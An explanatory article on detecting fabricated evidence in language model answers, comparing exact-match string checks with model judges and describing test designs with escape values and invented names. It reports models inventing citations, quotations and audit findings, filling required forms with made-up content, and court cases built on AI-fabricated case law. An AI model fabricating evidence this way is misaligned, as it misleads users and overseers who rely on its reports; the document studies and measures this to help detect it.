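# Detecting fabricated evidence in language model answers without a model judge

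## What counts as fabricated evidence

People often ask a language model to back up its answer with a source. Sometimes the source it cites does not exist, or exists but was not among the documents it was given. Suppose a town clerk gives a model three documents about a footbridge: an inspection log, the minutes of a council meeting and a letter from a contractor. She asks why the council closed the bridge and requests a source. The model answers that corrosion in the cables forced the closure and cites the "Harlow Structural Survey, 2019", which none of the three documents mentions.

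An *evidence slot* is a place in an answer reserved for support, such as a citation, quotation, source name, record number or required form field. The *source set* is the fixed documents or records, here the clerk's three documents, that the model received and against which someone checks its answer. An *entity* is a nameable item that can fill a slot, such as a person, organisation, document, identifier, date or number. An *unsupported entity* is one that the answer offers as evidence but that occurs nowhere in the source set, such as the Harlow survey. *Evidence fabrication* means filling an evidence slot with an unsupported entity or an invented quotation.

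"Fabricated evidence" describes how an answer relates to a set of documents and doesn't imply intent. Changing the documents can therefore change whether the same answer contains fabricated evidence. If the clerk had included the Harlow survey as a fourth document, the same citation would not have been fabricated.

Models can also fabricate evidence in form fields and tables. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) points out that models in commercial use mostly fill in forms. One of Usman's tests uses a support ticket that requires a representative quotation from a customer's phone call. Nobody transcribed the call, so any quotation in that field is invented. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model had to find nonsense phrases that the experimenters had hidden in documents. When it received a large batch, it returned the table they had asked for, with page numbers, supposed original wording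 and a reason for each find. The finds included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", both of which the model had invented. Someone reading only the table could not tell it from the result of a successful audit.

The *fabrication rate* is the share of filled evidence slots that hold unsupported entities. If a batch of answers has 50 filled slots and 6 of them hold such entities, the rate is 12%. Published figures often use a different denominator, so a rate is of little use for comparison unless its denominator is stated. Usman, for instance, counts whole outputs, so a form with three invented entries counts once.

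Many source sets come from *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program searches a collection for documents relevant to the question and gives them to the model to answer from. These documents can then serve as the source set for that one answer. Retrieval does not remove the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools of this type. "Hallucination" is a looser word than "fabrication", and people use it for many kinds of false statements as well as for invented sources.

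### Four errors that resemble fabrication

A false claim can rest on a real source. If the inspection log misdates a 1978 repair to 1987, and the model repeats 1987 and cites the log, the claim is wrong but the answer represents its evidence accurately. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists a legal version of this problem as "bad law", meaning a real case that a later court has overturned or set aside.

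*Misattribution* means citing an entity that appears in the source set but not in the source the answer names. For example, the engineer's name, Ruth Okafor, appears only in the contractor's letter, but the model attributes it to the council minutes. The clerk will check the wrong document first, but she can still find the name in the letter.

*Phantom Merge* (2026) gives a formal version of this distinction for agents, meaning models that take several steps, such as searches, before they answer. The agent settles on one item, the anchor *a*, and makes claims about it. Obs(*e*) ⊨ *c* means that the evidence the agent has seen about an item *e* supports the claim *c*. Cross-entity misattribution occurs when Obs(*a*) ⊭ *c* but Obs(*e*) ⊨ *c* for some other item *e*. A separate label covers requirements that leak into the claims from the user's own request. For example, a user asks for a quiet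 hotel, and the agent reports that the one it picked is quiet although no page it read had information about noise. *Phantom Merge* calls a claim a fabrication only if neither label fits and the claim contradicts a value that the agent observed for the anchor. This is narrower than the definition above because it excludes made-up details that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, such as the Harlow survey.

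A model also fabricates evidence when it cites a real source that does not support its claim. For example, it writes that floodwater caused the corrosion and cites the inspection log, but the log describes the corrosion without giving a cause. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* treats the legal equivalent as subtler than an invented case, because the cited case turns up in a database search and may concern a related area of law. Hicks recommends looking up the citation to catch a fake case and reading the case carefully to catch a misstated one.

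Definitions of "fabrication" vary, which affects the scores. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), a benchmark on Saudi and European data protection law, counts citing an existing but wrong article as "fabrication". It uses "invention" only for an article number outside the law's range, such as Article 57 of the Saudi statute. A model could therefore have a high "fabrication" score without citing any article that does not exist.

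A true fact absent from the sources is the hardest of the four cases to classify. Suppose the answer mentions in passing that the river under the bridge floods most winters, which is true but appears in none of the documents. The model presumably learned it in training. The sentence is unsupported, but it isn't fabricated evidence, because the answer offers nothing as evidence for it. By contrast, citing a real national bridge-safety regulation that is not among the three documents does count under the definition, because the clerk asked for a source from her documents and got something else. "Fabrication" is arguably a harsh word for citing a real regulation, but defining it this way gives a rule that a program can apply without information about the world. Distinguishing a real outside work from an invented one then requires a further check against outside records.

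### Model judges and exact match

A *model judge* is a language model that grades another model's answer. The tester gives it the question and the answer, usually with the sources and some instructions. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes three common arrangements: the judge scores a single answer, chooses between two, or picks the best from a larger set. A judge can handle paraphrase, and a tester can ask it whether a passage supports a claim, which matters for the inspection log that doesn't mention floodwater. But the judge's verdict is also the output of a language model, and the best judges tested in the paper stayed below 55% overall accuracy in detecting known failures.

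*Exact match* tests whether two strings (sequences of characters) are identical after *normalisation*, which applies stated, fixed rules to remove irrelevant differences such as case and spacing. With those two rules, "Harlow Structural Survey" matches "harlow  structural survey" but not "the Harlow report". The result is yes or no and is the same on every run. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) relies on this repeatability. Its scoring code compares answers with a stored key, so identical outputs always get identical scores. Exact match does not compare meanings. It can establish that "Harlow" occurs nowhere in the clerk's documents, and searching each document separately can expose the misattributed engineer, but it cannot establish what caused the corrosion.

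### Three controlled tests

In ordinary use, nobody knows beforehand whether an answer contains a fabrication. A controlled test removes that uncertainty because the tester builds the materials and so knows what a correct result looks like.

A *missing-evidence test* uses sources known to lack the information needed to fill the slot. For example, the clerk could delete every mention of the engineer and then ask for the engineer's name. Any name in the answer would be unsupported. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* includes such questions about plausible entities that appear nowhere in its documents. The only correct response is "Unknown" or an equivalent.

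A missing-evidence test has to offer the model an *escape value*, a permitted entry such as "not in the sources" that lets it leave a slot unfilled. Usman showed GPT-5.5 a social-media post with counts of likes and replies but no reply text. When asked in prose about the reaction, the model declined to characterise it in 98% of trials, by a model judge's count. When the same question came with a form whose required fields had no escape value, the model made up content in all 40 trials. The results of such a test therefore depend partly on the form, which is why *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* offers an escape value on every question.

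*Planted evidence* is false evidence that the tester puts into the sources to see whether the model adopts it. For example, the clerk might add a line to the council minutes that credits an imaginary Harlow survey with finding corrosion. If the model then cites the survey, it repeats a fabrication but has not fabricated anything in the sense defined above, because the survey is named in the source set. A search of the documents would not flag the citation, so the tester needs a separate list of what she planted.

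*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested models with planted data on questions they had no means of answering. When the data was about the wrong entity, models mostly stopped committing to an answer. They might have rejected it only because the mismatch was visible, so the experimenters also fabricated data about the right entity. Some models did not respond to any official-looking data. The others committed to an answer at least as often with this fabricated data as with real data.

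A *seeded answer* is an answer into which the tester writes a known fabrication, to measure whether the check finds it. The model that wrote the answer hardly matters, because the test is of the check. The clerk takes a correct answer that cites the inspection log, changes the citation to the Harlow survey and runs her check. If the check reports nothing, it has missed the fabrication. Wang and colleagues tested model judges on the same principle. They took reports and work records from research agents, used a language model to introduce one known failure at one known place, and left everything else unchanged. Two annotators then confirmed that each altered version contained the intended failure and that the original did not. The edit has to be small because a judge could otherwise spot the altered version by its length or style. The hidden phrases in *When Auditors Fabricate* served a similar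 purpose, though they were in the documents and the checker being tested was a model.

### Fabricated evidence in court

The best-documented cases outside the laboratory come from courts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, two lawyers had filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT made up. When the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*. His entry for *Mata* lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one of false quotation and seven of misrepresented case law. The fabricated cases and the false quotation count as fabricated evidence, while the misrepresented cases look more like real sources that do not support the claim.

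*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involve people who represent themselves, but according to Hicks, more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

The database is incomplete, and Charlotin describes it as a work in progress. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use remained an unconfirmed allegation. It does not attempt to track every fake citation in court filings, and it omits any that no judge notices. It also depends partly on contributions from the public, as The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) notes. Its coverage is strongest for the United States, where court information is easier to obtain. No one can calculate a fabrication rate from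 the database, because it does not count the filings in which the citations were fine.

Charlotin does not think the total is large, all things considered. His quarterly counts for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, which he attributes mainly to better models and tools. The fourth quarter was still under way when Robert wrote, with 117 so far. Academic references may show the same trend. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* relays a *Nature* report on an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, which found that recent models almost never cited nonexistent academic sources.

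Invented quotations are fabricated evidence too, so fewer invented titles need not mean less invented evidence. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes a February opinion in which the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit said that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. In May a federal judge in Louisiana found seven quotations in one lawyer's brief that either did not appear in the rulings cited or misrepresented them. The Straits Times reports that a law clerk had already caught other fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer then asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it.

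## Choosing between a string check and a model judge

A string check, here an exact-match search, can determine whether "Harlow Structural Survey" appears in the clerk's documents. But someone has to read the inspection log to find out whether it gives floodwater as the cause of the corrosion, and a model judge is a cheap substitute for that reader.

An answer can contain invented evidence even when every name in it is real. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) had a language model condense business emails into notes like those AI systems store as memories. One email asked Lynn and Steve whether logistics could build a report. The note read "Lynn works with Steve in logistics". A string search finds both names and the department in the email, but the email contains no information about who works with whom.

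Changes to small words can also escape a search for names. *MEDFABRIC* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of its medical answers with a copy containing one altered fact. In one copy, higher mortality in patients "with" head injuries became higher mortality in patients "without" them. Looking up the names and numbers would not reveal the edit. If the sentence were presented as a quotation, exact match would catch it every time, because a quotation has to match its source word for word. One detector that compared answers with evidence caught 76.5% of the altered numbers and 58.8% of the flipped negations. Kwok and colleagues explain that a dose either appears in the passage or doesn't, whereas a flipped negation leaves all the other words in place.

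### Repeatability, cost and checking the result

Unlike exact match, a language model can give different results for the same input, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random variation from its output. In early runs for *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), one test case produced the same verdicts in nine of ten runs on one day and the opposite answer in all three runs six days later. The variation was in the models under test, but a model judge is also a language model and could vary in the same way.

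The order of two answers can also affect a judge's verdict. Kwok and colleagues showed judges a true answer beside its altered copy, asked which one was fabricated, and then swapped the order. Two Qwen models gave consistent verdicts on only 51% to 54% of the pairs. A Phi model picked whichever answer came first 97% of the time. These are open models of modest size, and the collection deliberately includes difficult pairs, so a tester would probably get better results with a leading commercial model on easy material.

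Price is a weaker argument against judges than it once was. Kwon made 400 calls to a small commercial model for about 16 cents, though each call covered only one sentence. Judging a research agent's whole record means processing far more text, and Wang and colleagues found that more accurate set-ups were generally more expensive. A string check costs almost nothing to run, and the documents never leave the clerk's computer, but someone has to spend time writing and testing the normalisation rules.

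The string check has a clearer advantage when someone disputes a result. If it reports that the Harlow survey is missing, the clerk can search her documents for "Harlow" to confirm it. A judge can explain its verdict, but the explanation is more model output that someone has to check. Asking the judge for quotations from the source helps, because a program can verify them by exact match. In Kwon's tests the judge supplied a quotation for 89 of 90 items, though it wasn't required to. Requiring citations can also improve the verdict. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) numbered the source sentences and made the judge cite one for each complaint, which cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

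### How well judges find inserted faults

REFLECT, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, contains 472 pairs, each made up of an original and an altered version. The fault is in an agent's reasoning in 140 pairs, in its use of tools such as search in 132, and in its final report in 200. In the main test, each of fourteen judges scored the two versions separately and succeeded on a pair only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The best success rates were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports, and no judge led in all three.

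These percentages are lower than coin-tossing would give, but a tie counts as a failure, so the comparison is misleading. A judge that overlooks the fault will often give both versions the same marks, and two models scored 0% on reasoning. The judges also had to do more than look for fabrications. For reasoning records, for example, they had to rate coherence, agreement with the evidence, density of information and quality of synthesis. A judge asked only to find invented sources might do better.

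Invented evidence is also only part of the benchmark. In 35 of the reasoning pairs, the altered version contains a citation, finding or author's position that appears in none of the retrieved sources. Wang and colleagues group these with 36 pairs in which the agent left out relevant evidence, and the best judge succeeded on 38.0% of that group. The corresponding group for reports combines false citations, invented facts and missing support, and the best judge succeeded on 51.8% of it.

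Model judges did much better when they scored smaller pieces. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 37.1% to 55.7% when it scored single steps instead of a whole reasoning record, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24.1% to 55.4%. The gains were similar for reports. A single verdict on a long answer is therefore a poor way to look for one false citation.

The judge also needs the source the answer was based on. Kumar and colleagues describe a system that received three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house and answered that the passages did not allow an estimate, although one of them gave a price per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three runs, but flagged it when given the passages too. On a standard collection of such answers, the most capable judge without the sources did worse than a mid-range judge with them.

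Kwok and colleagues measured the judge's macro F1 when it is given the wrong passage. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, "true" and "fabricated". Each label's F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where *precision* (P) is the share of answers given that label that were labeled correctly, and *recall* (R) is the share of answers that should have the label that were given it. A model that gives every answer the same label scores 33.3%.

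| Passage given to the model | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 91.3% | 71.1% |
| The best match from an automatic search | 89.5% | 68.2% |
| None | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| A wrong one | 47.2% | 35.0% |

The fall from 91% to 35% reported in the paper's abstract combines the top score of GPT-4o with the bottom score of a much smaller model. GPT-4o alone fell from 91.3% to 47.2%, which is below its score with no passage, so the wrong passages made its answers worse. Those passages were a deliberate stress test, since automatic search found the right one for more than nine questions in ten. Kwok and colleagues also made the collection hard on purpose by keeping an altered answer only if a judge had mistaken it for the true one. Three annotators with biomedical training, working from short extracts, scored only 53.3%.

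### When the source contradicts the judge's training

Checking an answer against a fixed source set means following the documents even where they are wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether model judges do this. They gave thirteen judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. Then they replaced the reference with a different name. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, they changed it from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. The judges should then have marked a candidate answer naming Joyce John II as correct.

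With randomly chosen replacements of this kind, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% on science questions and by 27 to 37 percentage points on the other three question sets. The judges' errors were mostly rejections of answers that matched the reference. When the replacement was the judge's own answer to the question, there was almost no loss, which suggests that the judges could do the task but relied on what they had learned in training over the reference. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, while asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

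GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any set, so the problem may be disappearing. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge when judging, based on a comparison with human labels on only 50 examples, but it suggests that stronger models could instead make this bias worse. It infers this from how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information, so GPT-5's scores are more direct evidence about judging.

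This risk is probably small for the clerk, because no model has learned much about her footbridge. Lee and colleagues found smaller losses when the replacement was an obscure person or when the fact in question changes quickly. The risk is greater when planted evidence contradicts a well-known fact, because a judge may grade the answer against real-world facts when the tester wants it graded against the documents. A string comparison avoids this problem because it doesn't use stored knowledge.

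Style can influence a judge too. Lee and colleagues list earlier studies in which judges gave better marks to answers that were longer, neatly formatted or free of expressions of doubt. Some judges also favoured their own output. Those studies concern grading in general, so it is uncertain how much a confident tone helps an invented citation get past a judge. A string check is unaffected by tone, but a vague citation such as "a structural survey from 2019" gives it no title to look up.

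### The same answers under two judges

Mohammadi's pilot study shows how much a measured rate can depend on the judge. An advisory assistant received a three-part question and a short reference text that usually covered only one or two of the parts. For example, a student might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score the university requires and whether a 70% average is enough. The study had 30 such cases, and two models each answered every case five times.

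Without an instruction to keep to the text, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the reference material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. When Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from the reference material and point out any gaps, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged all the answers, including its own.

When Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, judged the same answers, it found many more covered parts in which the answering model had used the text but added something unsupported. With the extra instruction in place, the first judge had put the share of such parts at 2% for Haiku and 8% for Llama, while Sonnet put it at 17% and 19%. Most of the remaining faults were exaggerations, such as changing "most programmes require 6.5" to "the score needed is 6.5". A search for "6.5" would pass that answer. Such cases are hard for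 both model judges and people to assess. Mohammadi's own labels agreed with the first judge on 20 of 30 parts and with the second on 22.

Even the ranking of the two models depended on the judge. Without the extra instruction, Haiku led Llama by 10 percentage points in the share of parts handled correctly under the first judge, but trailed by 2 points, well within the margin of error, under the second. This was a small study by one researcher, and both judges came from the same model family, but it gives reason to doubt rankings based on a single judge.

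Ready-made scores can also penalise the behaviour a tester wants. Mohammadi tried RAGAS, a common tool that uses a language model to measure how much of an answer its sources support, on twenty answers. All twenty scored below full marks, including five in which he had found nothing unsupported. RAGAS counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement, so a model could lose marks for using an escape value correctly.

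### The case for judges

Word matching also has serious failures. ROUGE scores measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, and researchers often label an answer as hallucinated when one of these scores, ROUGE-L, is low. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, then calculates an F1 from the share of each text that this series covers. Suppose the reference is "1978" and the answer is "The council's contractor repaired the bridge in 1978". The only shared word is one of the answer's eight words and the whole of the reference, so precision is 1/8, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.22. With the usual threshold of 0.3, this correct answer counts as a hallucination.

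*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from ROUGE and from a model judge, GPT-4o mini, with human labels on 200 answers to general-knowledge questions. ROUGE had a precision of 0.401, meaning that about three in five of the answers it flagged were fine, while the judge had a precision of 0.736. Both had a recall of 0.957, so the judge raised far fewer false alarms without missing more errors. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary answers. The choice of labels still affected research results. One method of detecting hallucinations scored 0.852 against ROUGE's labels and 0.584 against the judge's, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

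This is strong evidence against using word overlap to decide whether an answer is correct. It bears less directly on searching for a name or quotation, since a search for "1978" in the right document would have succeeded. But exact match also misses paraphrases, as "the Harlow report" shows, while a judge can often tell that two phrases refer to the same thing. Judges are also very good at simple comparisons when nothing contradicts their training. In tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o was right about 97% to 99% of the time when given the original references.

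Kwon compared rules and judges on a harder problem. When an AI system saves a note to memory, "someone said Alice was promoted" can turn into "Alice was promoted", which presents hearsay as fact. FACTWASH looks for this with word lists and fixed rules. On 44 real notes, 20 of which had this fault, its recall was 0.95 and its precision 0.73, which works out to 19 faulty notes caught and 7 false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge caught 6 and raised no false alarms. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 10 and raised one. The judges tended to pass a note if its main fact had survived, even when the note no longer expressed doubt about it.

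The result reversed on 46 items with unusual phrasing written to defeat the word lists, where Haiku had a recall of 0.92 and the rules 0.58. Neither produced false alarms. The rules may also have had an advantage on the real notes, because Kwon reports the same precision and recall for the collection used to tune them. On a separate set of business emails, where lost hearsay was rare, the rules' precision was only 0.34. Kwon doesn't claim that either method is better overall, and notes that the comparison covers two models and one set of instructions.

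Kwon concludes that a word list can work when there are a limited number of ways to express the thing being detected. English has few explicit negations, and a list of them reached an F1 of 0.91 on new documents. Writers can attribute a claim to someone else in countless ways, and the list for those matched only about half of the attributions. Adding forty phrases raised recall on the examples Kwon had already seen from 25% to 92%, but recall on fresh examples was just 14%. The same reasoning suggests using exact match to check titles, people's names and record numbers, because a fixed source set contains a finite number of them and a program can search it all. Exact match is less suited to indirect references, because nobody can list every way an answer might allude to these items.

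### Using both

The two methods work best in sequence, with the string check first. It removes names that don't occur in the source and quotations that don't match it, and locates the rest so that the judge can receive the relevant passage. That passage can be short. In one experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the judge's recall.

A cruder word comparison can help when nobody knows which passage is right. Kwok and colleagues gave a model correct passages half the time and wrong ones otherwise, then measured how many words each passage shared with the question. Answering only the half of cases with the most overlap raised macro F1 from 61.0% to 74.2%. The wrong passages shared almost no words with the questions, so they were easy to screen out, and wrong passages on the right topic would be a harder test.

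Using a judge to look for fabrications that the string check missed calls for some caution. Kwon had a model flag notes that the rules had passed. This worked on artificial examples, but on real notes the model added three flags, all of them wrong. Three cases prove little, but they are a reason to have a person review a judge's additional flags before counting them. Published results should also report the string check's count and the judge's count separately, because a new judge can change only the judge's count.

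An entailment model, a smaller language tool trained only to decide whether one statement follows from another text, is an option between a string check and a full model judge. Kumar and colleagues built a checker around one. It found slightly more errors than a full judge in answers that kept close to their sources, with a quarter fewer false alarms, but did little better than chance on summaries that reworded their sources. Kwok and colleagues tested a ready-made entailment model that did similarly poorly, scoring 56.6% even with the correct passage.

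The table assumes that the judge receives the relevant passage and that someone has compared a sample of its verdicts with human labels. A string match shows only that the text occurs in the source.

| Type of slot | Question asked | Suitable method | When to use both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document title or source name | Does this name occur in the source set? | String check | When an unmatched name could be a paraphrase, such as "the Harlow report" |
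| Record number, date or amount | Does this value occur in the cited document? | String check | When the same value could refer to something else |
| Quotation | Does the source contain these words in this order? | String check | When the quotation has to support a particular claim |
| Person or organisation | Does this name occur in the cited document? | String check on each document separately | When the answer also describes a role or relationship |
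| Citation attached to a claim | Does the cited passage support the claim? | Model judge | Always: the string check confirms that the source exists and helps to find the passage |
| Summary of a finding | Does the answer go further than the source? | Model judge, with a person reviewing close cases | When the summary contains names or numbers to look up |
| Field with an escape value | Did the model leave the slot unfilled? | String check for the permitted entry | When the model may decline in its own words |

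## Building tests in which the evidence is missing

In a missing-evidence test, any entry other than the escape value is wrong, so a program can score the slot by checking for that value, even though it cannot judge whether an answer is reasonable. The test has five steps: writing or selecting the sources, confirming that the item is absent, asking for it in an evidence slot, offering or withholding an escape value, and scoring the entry by code.

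### One question from source text to score

Suppose the clerk wants to know whether a model will invent an engineer's name. She takes the contractor's letter, replaces Ruth Okafor with an invented engineer, and writes two versions of one sentence:

- Answerable: "Our engineer, Ilse Tarnwick, examined the cables on 3 May and advises closing the bridge."
- Unanswerable: "Our engineer examined the cables on 3 May and advises closing the bridge."

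The rest of the letter and the other two documents stay the same. The second version still mentions an engineer. If it didn't, the question would rest on a false assumption, and the model might decline for that reason instead.

She then confirms that the name is absent from the unanswerable version. Searching for "Tarnwick" and "Ilse" will find leftovers such as a signature or an email address. It won't find indirect clues, such as a line in the minutes saying that the contractor's founder inspected the cables himself, so she also has to read the documents. Reading them takes a few minutes for three short documents but is impractical for several hundred.

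For both versions she asks "Who examined the cables?" and provides a form with one field. The instructions say to enter the name exactly as it appears in the documents, or "not in the sources" if they don't give it. The program checks for an exact match, so a model that writes "the letter doesn't name her engineer" would fail even though it behaved correctly. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* handles this with instructions such as "Reply with only the number", or by having the model put its answer after the words "Final answer".

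The program normalises the entry and gives it one of these scores:

| Model's entry | Letter names the engineer | Letter omits the name |
|---|---|---|
| Ilse Tarnwick | Correct | Probable fault in the test |
| not in the sources | Missed an available answer | Correct |
| Daniel Reeve, who chairs the council and appears in the minutes | Wrong person from the sources | Wrong person from the sources |
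| Maria Hughes, who appears in none of the documents | Unsupported entity | Unsupported entity |
| Output that the program cannot read | Format failure | Format failure |

A model that answers "Daniel Reeve" is wrong, but it has not invented anyone, because Reeve appears in the documents. Maria Hughes does not, so the program has to search the documents as well as check the answer key to tell the two errors apart. If the model answers "Ilse Tarnwick" when the letter omits her, the clerk should suspect that the name still appears somewhere in her materials, because a model is unlikely to guess it by chance.

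For this test, the number of unanswerable questions is a better denominator for the fabrication rate than the usual one, the number of filled slots. Almost every filled slot here is wrong, so the usual rate would be close to 100% whether a model filled one slot in fifty or all of them. If the clerk asks 20 unanswerable questions and gets six names that occur nowhere in her documents, the rate is 6/20, or 30%.

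### Why the names should be invented

If the clerk had kept Ruth Okafor's name, a model might have known it from a local news report in its training data and given it even though the letter omitted it. The entry would still be unsupported, but the clerk couldn't tell whether the model had remembered the name or made it up. The model could also have answered the answerable version correctly without reading the letter.

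An invented name largely removes both problems, since no training data connects Ilse Tarnwick with the bridge. A model can still guess, so a question whose answer is a name or record number makes a better test item than one with only two or three likely answers, such as whether the bridge is steel or timber.

Invented names also have to look ordinary so that the model can't recognize the test from them. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* draws the names for its documents and its unanswerable questions from the same pool. The tester can also change the names and generate new documents for each round, which helps if training data includes an earlier version of the test.

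### Offering or withholding an escape value

If the form offers an escape value, such as "not found", the test measures whether the model uses it when the evidence is missing. A required field with no escape value leaves the model able only to enter something false or break the form. Such forms are worth testing if the organisation already uses them.

*Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes a working system that fills in application forms from a student's documents and uses an escape value when information is missing. For example, if the form asks about felony convictions and the student has uploaded no legal records, the model has to return a code meaning "insufficient context", and the system then asks the student. In automated testing, the system flagged about 15–20% of questions this way. That seems plausible for forms with many optional questions,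 but the flag rate alone cannot show whether the system flagged the right ones.

### Why answerable questions are needed too

A program that always enters "not in the sources" would get a perfect score on unanswerable questions but be useless. It would get the answerable version of each question wrong. Both versions should use the same wording, so that a difference in results can't come from one being harder to understand.

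In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) show how misleading one half of the test can be. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers and gave each to eight recent models in two forms. One form offered the correct answer, three wrong answers and the option to abstain. The other replaced the correct answer with a fourth wrong one, so abstaining was the only right choice.

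Across the eight models, removing the correct answer raised abstention by an average of only 5.05 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for just two, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra abstained about 74% of the time when the correct answer was missing, but that figure alone makes it look more careful than it was, because it also abstained 63.0% of the time when the correct answer was present. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained when the correct answer was present.

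Astra still had the highest overall score, 0.541, which counts both correct answers and correct abstentions as successes. Frequent abstention can therefore raise a model's score when half the items have no valid answer, and a single combined score does not show how many of the successes were abstentions.

The models in this study were given no source text and had to rely on what they had learned in training. Some of Astra's abstentions on answerable questions may have been sensible, because it might not have learned the finding. The clerk's test is less ambiguous, because a model that enters "not in the sources" when the letter names Ilse Tarnwick has missed information it was given.

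### PhantomFill and the effect of the form

Usman built PhantomFill to measure how the answer format affects fabrication. The main test uses 40 social-media posts with the text of the replies left out. The model has to describe how people reacted, in one of three formats:

- Two to four sentences of prose.
- A form in which every field accepts an escape value, either "insufficient evidence" or a null entry.
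- A form that requires a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation, with no escape value.

Both forms use JSON, a text format with labelled fields, so code can check the fields and calculate two rates. The *Coerced Fabrication Rate* is the share of outputs from the required form that give concrete values for unanswerable fields. The *Escape Utilization Rate* is 1 minus the fabrication rate on the form with escape values.

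Prose answers have no fields to check, so a model judge scored them. A second judge from another model family agreed with it 93% of the time, and the first judge found no fabrication in control answers about posts with real replies. The prose figures are less certain than those in the other two columns, but judge errors on that scale could not explain the largest gaps.

Usman tested nine open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, and four commercial ones. The table gives the percentage of outputs that contained fabrication, with models listed from the lowest rate in prose to the highest. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except for Opus, which had 53 trials on each form.

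| Model | Prose, scored by a judge | Form with escape values | Form requiring entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
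| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The form had the clearest effect on GPT-5.5, whose fabrication rate rose from 2% on the prose question to 100% on the required form. On that form it reported, for example, that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. The missing escape value explains the increase better than the larger number of separate items a form asks for, because GPT-5.5 fabricated nothing when the form had escape values.

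Adding an escape value did little to reduce fabrication in most of the other models. Eight of the nine open-weight models still fabricated in at least 92% of trials. Usman writes that all nine ignored the option, but Gemma 4 26B fabricated in 60% of trials, well below its 88% in prose.

In a further test, software forced the output of five open-weight models to fit the form, so they couldn't decline in prose. Each model had 40 trials with the escape value available. None used it for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation, but two used it for the level of controversy, twelve times in total. Usman infers that the models avoid the escape value where using it would mean giving up an answer. The counts are consistent with that, but they could also reflect training examples in which some fields are rarely empty.

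Claude Haiku's rate on the required form was 0% because it wrote a prose explanation in all 40 trials instead of filling in the form. Opus did the same in 39 of 53. These responses are honest, but a program that requires a completed form would treat them as errors. Tests should therefore count format failures separately, so that a model that never completes the form isn't mistaken for one that completes it truthfully.

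The second set of tests used 20 support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in every required form and in neither of the other formats. It invented the customer's sentiment in all 20 forms, complaints in 3 and quotations in none. It could write "no quote available" in the quotation field, but it had to choose the sentiment from a fixed list. Its fabrication rate is 100% counted by form but 38% counted by field (23 of 60).

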